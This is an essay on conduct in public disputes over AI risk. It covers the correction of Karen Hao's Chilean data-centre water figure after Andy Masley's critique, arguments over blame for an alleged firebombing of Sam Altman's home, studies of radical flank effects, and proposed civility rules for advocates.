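Karen Hao is a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* is highly critical of OpenAI and the wider industry. She wrote in it that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. In November 2025 Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruist organisation in Washington, pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* that this couldn't be right. He divided Hao's figure for the town's water use by its population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than people need to drink. He guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

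Hao and Masley then discussed the number in the comments under his post. By their account, it came from a freedom-of-information request. Hao had found it strange before publication and had asked the water authority about the units, but got no answer. Several Chilean journalists and organisations told her it was right, so she used it. She promised to ask again, and to send her collaborator to the office in person if necessary. Masley thanked her and explained that the units had to be cubic metres, mainly because a separate document from the local authorities gave almost the same number in those units.

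Hao soon acknowledged the error on X, and in December she published a correction. In it, she explained that the government document had used the wrong units, thanked Masley and took "full responsibility" (Hao, 2025). The data centre could have used 1.045 times as much water as the residents, not 1,045 times. She also corrected her statement that AI could "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year, because most of that water returns to its source. Masley added a note to the top of his post to commend her.

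This is close to how a dispute about a number ought to go, though Masley made mistakes too. He said that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500. A factor of about 1,000 came from the units, and the rest came from his assumption that the data centre would use only about a fifth of its permitted water, as another Google site does. Hao rejects any such discount as speculation, and notes that Amazon asked to raise its permitted water use at three Spanish data centres by 48%. Masley also converted 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year instead of 1.39 billion, although this makes little difference to his conclusion. And he asked how someone with an engineering degree from MIT could have missed the error, which was irrelevant to how much water the data centre would use.

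Timnit Gebru posted about the error on 17 November. According to Blockchain.News' *AI Ethics Debate* (2025), an unreliable summary on a cryptocurrency site, she described it as a units typo found by an effective altruist, and criticised the movement's beliefs about advanced AI. Émile Torres accused effective altruists of harassment, and others replied that correcting a fact isn't abuse.

"Typo" is a fair description of the cause, since somebody wrote one unit for another, but it is misleading about the effect, because a data centre that uses a thousand times as much water as a town is very different from one that uses about the same amount. Whether an effective altruist found the error has no bearing on whether the correction is accurate.

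The reply to Torres is right about Masley's post, which was long, full of numbers and open to an answer. But it doesn't cover everything that follows a correction, because fair comments can add up to a pile-on. One reader told Hao that her first answer dodged responsibility, that he wouldn't buy her book on principle, and that she could still "fix your reputation in my mind" by confessing. Another reader mocked him by copying his comment's structure, insulted his career, and later admitted to trolling and to writing half the reply with a language model.

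Neither comment amounts to harassment, though the first was tiresome and the second cruel. To support that charge, Torres would need to point to threats, abuse or a flood of messages. Those would be the fault of the people who sent them and anyone who urged them on. If a detailed blog post about a wrong number counts as harassment, authors can use the charge to avoid correcting any error.

Masley was also accused of a conflict of interest. A *WIRED* article republished by Undark (2025) reports that an AI industry group had approvingly shared one of his posts about energy, and that he keeps a long disclaimer denying that the industry pays him. The article also accepts the correction while keeping the concern, which supporters on both sides rarely did. Experts told *WIRED*'s reporter, Molly Taft, that data centres' water use is less of a risk in many places than people think, but can be a serious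 problem where water is scarce. A request to supply one data centre with more water than all of a town's residents use, during a long drought, is still worth worrying about.

### Who is to blame for an attack?

After someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, critics blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Advocates tell the public that AI companies may soon kill everyone.
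2. Some listeners believe them.
3. Anyone who believes this could conclude that attacking the people in charge would save lives.
4. Among millions of listeners, somebody will eventually act on that conclusion.
5. Advocates can foresee this, so they share the blame and should stop giving the warnings.

The first two steps are true, and the fourth is plausible. If 100 million people hear the warnings and one in 20 million responds with violence, there will be five attackers in an audience too large for any advocate to vet.

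Yudkowsky's position mainly answers the third step. He has argued since 2023 that only an international treaty, enforced by governments on everyone, could stop the technology. If he is right, hurting one executive is useless as well as wrong, because the company and its rivals would carry on, and politicians would be less willing to listen to anyone who wants a treaty. His critics point out that he also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. That proposal is frightening and people may reasonably reject it, but it concerns states enforcing a law, as they do with other treaties, and does not justify an individual attacking someone with a petrol bomb.

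This reply is incomplete, since someone who opposes violence only because it doesn't work may change their mind when it seems to work. Advocates should also say that attacking people in their homes is wrong even if you are certain they are dangerous, because violent fanatics have been certain too.

The fifth step fails for a different reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If anyone who publicises the danger shares the blame for the attack, then Altman is partly to blame for the attack on his own house, which is absurd. Whether a warning should continue depends mostly on whether it is true. By the fifth step's reasoning, people should also stop warning about climate change, a dangerous drug or a corrupt government, since any of those warnings could enrage somebody.

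An advocate can be innocent of an attack and still have a duty to make the next one less likely, especially when doing so takes little effort. The warning "This technology could kill everyone, and governments should stop it" is complete, and adding "These five men are murdering your children" only supplies a list of targets. If more careful wording halved the rate in the example, it would prevent two or three attacks without hiding anything from the public. Elmore, for instance, has compared people who build AI to those who took part in the Holocaust without expecting a trial. She wants them to leave their jobs, and her group gets voters to talk to their representatives, but a listener who takes the comparison literally may turn to violence.

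If people connected to Leading the Future were behind the "John Doomer" account and its picture of a rifle, some of the accusers are being inconsistent, because someone who thinks violent language causes violence shouldn't write it, even as parody.

PauseAI and other groups disavowed the attack. An earlier case shows what a thorough disavowal involves. In November 2025, according to *WIRED*, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a small group, separate from PauseAI, that had blockaded the company's doors. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and told the police, and when he disappeared it warned the AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat.

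Those employees had to wonder whether somebody was coming to their office with a weapon. Most of them don't decide what OpenAI builds, and some work on making it safer. A group worried mainly about its image might have kept quiet and hoped he would calm down.

### Do radicals help the moderates?

Some activists suspect that an extreme wing is useful because it makes everyone else look reasonable, and there is some evidence for this. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics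 didn't have this effect.

In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments that seem to show the opposite. Protests that blocked roads or vandalised property lowered support for the movement that staged them, and in five of the six experiments they also lowered support for its cause.

The two findings are probably consistent. People in the later experiments could compare two separate groups, while those in the earlier ones judged the movement that had done the damage. So radicals may help moderates when the public can tell the two apart, and hurt them when it can't.

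Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the whole country heard about the protests, so the study had no comparison group, and other news that month could explain the 2.6-point rise.

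None of this is a good reason to tolerate radicals in AI safety. Friends of the Earth was famous before the motorway protests, whereas few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and hostile politicians have no reason to explain the difference. Firebombing a house is also much more serious than blocking traffic. And online experiments measure what strangers think for a few minutes, while safety groups depend on senators and company employees, who may never again agree to meet a movement that frightened them. Even a group that cared only about its popularity would have to separate itself clearly from violent people to benefit from the contrast.

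### Rules for members

People in these disputes have proposed or followed four main rules. Each one costs something and has cases where it is hard to apply.

| Rule | What it costs | The hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct allies' false claims as well as opponents' | Friends, and sometimes funding | The ally is already facing a pile-on |
| Don't send followers to a target | Attention | The target is powerful, and people need to know who it is |
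| Criticise conduct, not character | The satisfaction of an insult | A person's record of dishonesty is relevant |
| Disavow threats promptly | Little | Critics demand a disavowal of every stranger's post |

Correcting allies is the most valuable of these, because people more readily believe a correction from someone who has no reason to want it. It is also the hardest on the person who does it. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 post about a paper that criticised research on existential risk from inside the effective altruism community, says that its two authors "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it, partly because people feared it would put off funders. A movement that wants its members to correct one another has to make sure they keep their jobs when they do. If an ally is getting a thousand messages a day, sending a private note first is kinder and usually faster,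 as long as the public correction follows.

The rule about followers depends on who the target is. Masley had to name Hao's book so that readers could check his claim, and a bestselling author can expect reviews. If Dana wants to rebut a student with 200 followers, she can describe the argument without linking to the account. Someone with a large account should also tell their followers when a mistake has already had enough replies, because the person who brought the crowd has the best chance of stopping it.

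Criticism of conduct can still be harsh. "You promised to publish your safety tests and you haven't" is much harder to dismiss than "sellout". One of Barnett's critics declined to call him a traitor because the word turns a single action into a permanent trait, and offered "a betrayal of sorts" instead. That is still a serious accusation, but Barnett could answer it by saying what he had and hadn't promised. If character is the issue, as when someone asks the public to trust their word, the critic should list the occasions on which that person lied.

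Disavowals need a threshold. In an older dispute, a critic accused effective altruists of attacking a woman of colour and cited five tweets from people with hardly any followers. By that standard every large movement is guilty of something every day, and its members would do nothing but apologise. A group should speak up when someone commits or threatens violence for its cause, when a prominent member encourages abuse, or when the culprit has used its channels. After an attack like the one on Altman's home, it could write this:

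> Somebody attacked a man's home last night. It was wrong, and it would be wrong whatever he had done. We don't know whether the attacker had any connection with us. We are checking, and we'll give the police anything we find. We remove anyone who suggests violence in our groups.

The statement has no "but" in it, because a sentence such as "we condemn violence, but people are understandably frightened" will strike most readers as an excuse, even though people are frightened. The group can repeat its warnings about AI the following week. The statement also promises only what the group itself can do, since nobody can speak for a movement without a leader. When some effective altruists said that Elmore didn't speak for them, others pointed out that she had organised for the movement at Harvard and written one of its most influential posts. Outsiders can't be expected to follow that argument,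 so it is better to say "she was wrong to call him a traitor" than "she isn't really one of us".

### Does restraint disarm one side?

Many effective altruists have doubts about responding to attacks with restraint. They say that it takes only one person to start a fight, and that someone who keeps cooperating with an opponent who cheats will keep losing. Accelerationists have money, a podcast and influence with the president. If they call safety advocates a cult and the advocates reply with cited evidence, the public may remember only the accusation.

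A movement that treats every reply as uncivil will lose arguments it should win, so the objection to staying silent is correct. But advocates can follow the four rules and still expose a secret donor, publish a subpoena, campaign against a politician or tell a friend that joining Anthropic is a terrible mistake.

The comparison with cheating also assumes that cheats gain by it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, so restraint is a sacrifice. Insults may not work that way, because they tend to make undecided people trust the attacker less. If so, politeness is the better choice even when the other side is rude. Threats are worse than insults, since a single threat can discredit years of work. Angry posts do get more attention, however, so an unknown group that needs to be noticed gives something up by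 staying calm.

Retaliation also has to target the person responsible. If David Sacks exaggerates, a safety advocate can say so and trust his next claim less. But if a thousand people jeer at a junior engineer who shared his post, they don't affect Sacks, and they give the engineer a good reason to agree with him.

These cases suggest that giving reasons works better than insults, though they are too few to prove it. Masley sent Hao four reasons why her units were wrong, and she changed her book within weeks. Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout, which by her account struck a nerve and got into magazines, but he still went to Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to Elmore, because changing a number is much easier than giving up a job. A fairer test is whether anyone else turned down an offer from Anthropic after seeing what she wrote, but nobody seems to have counted.
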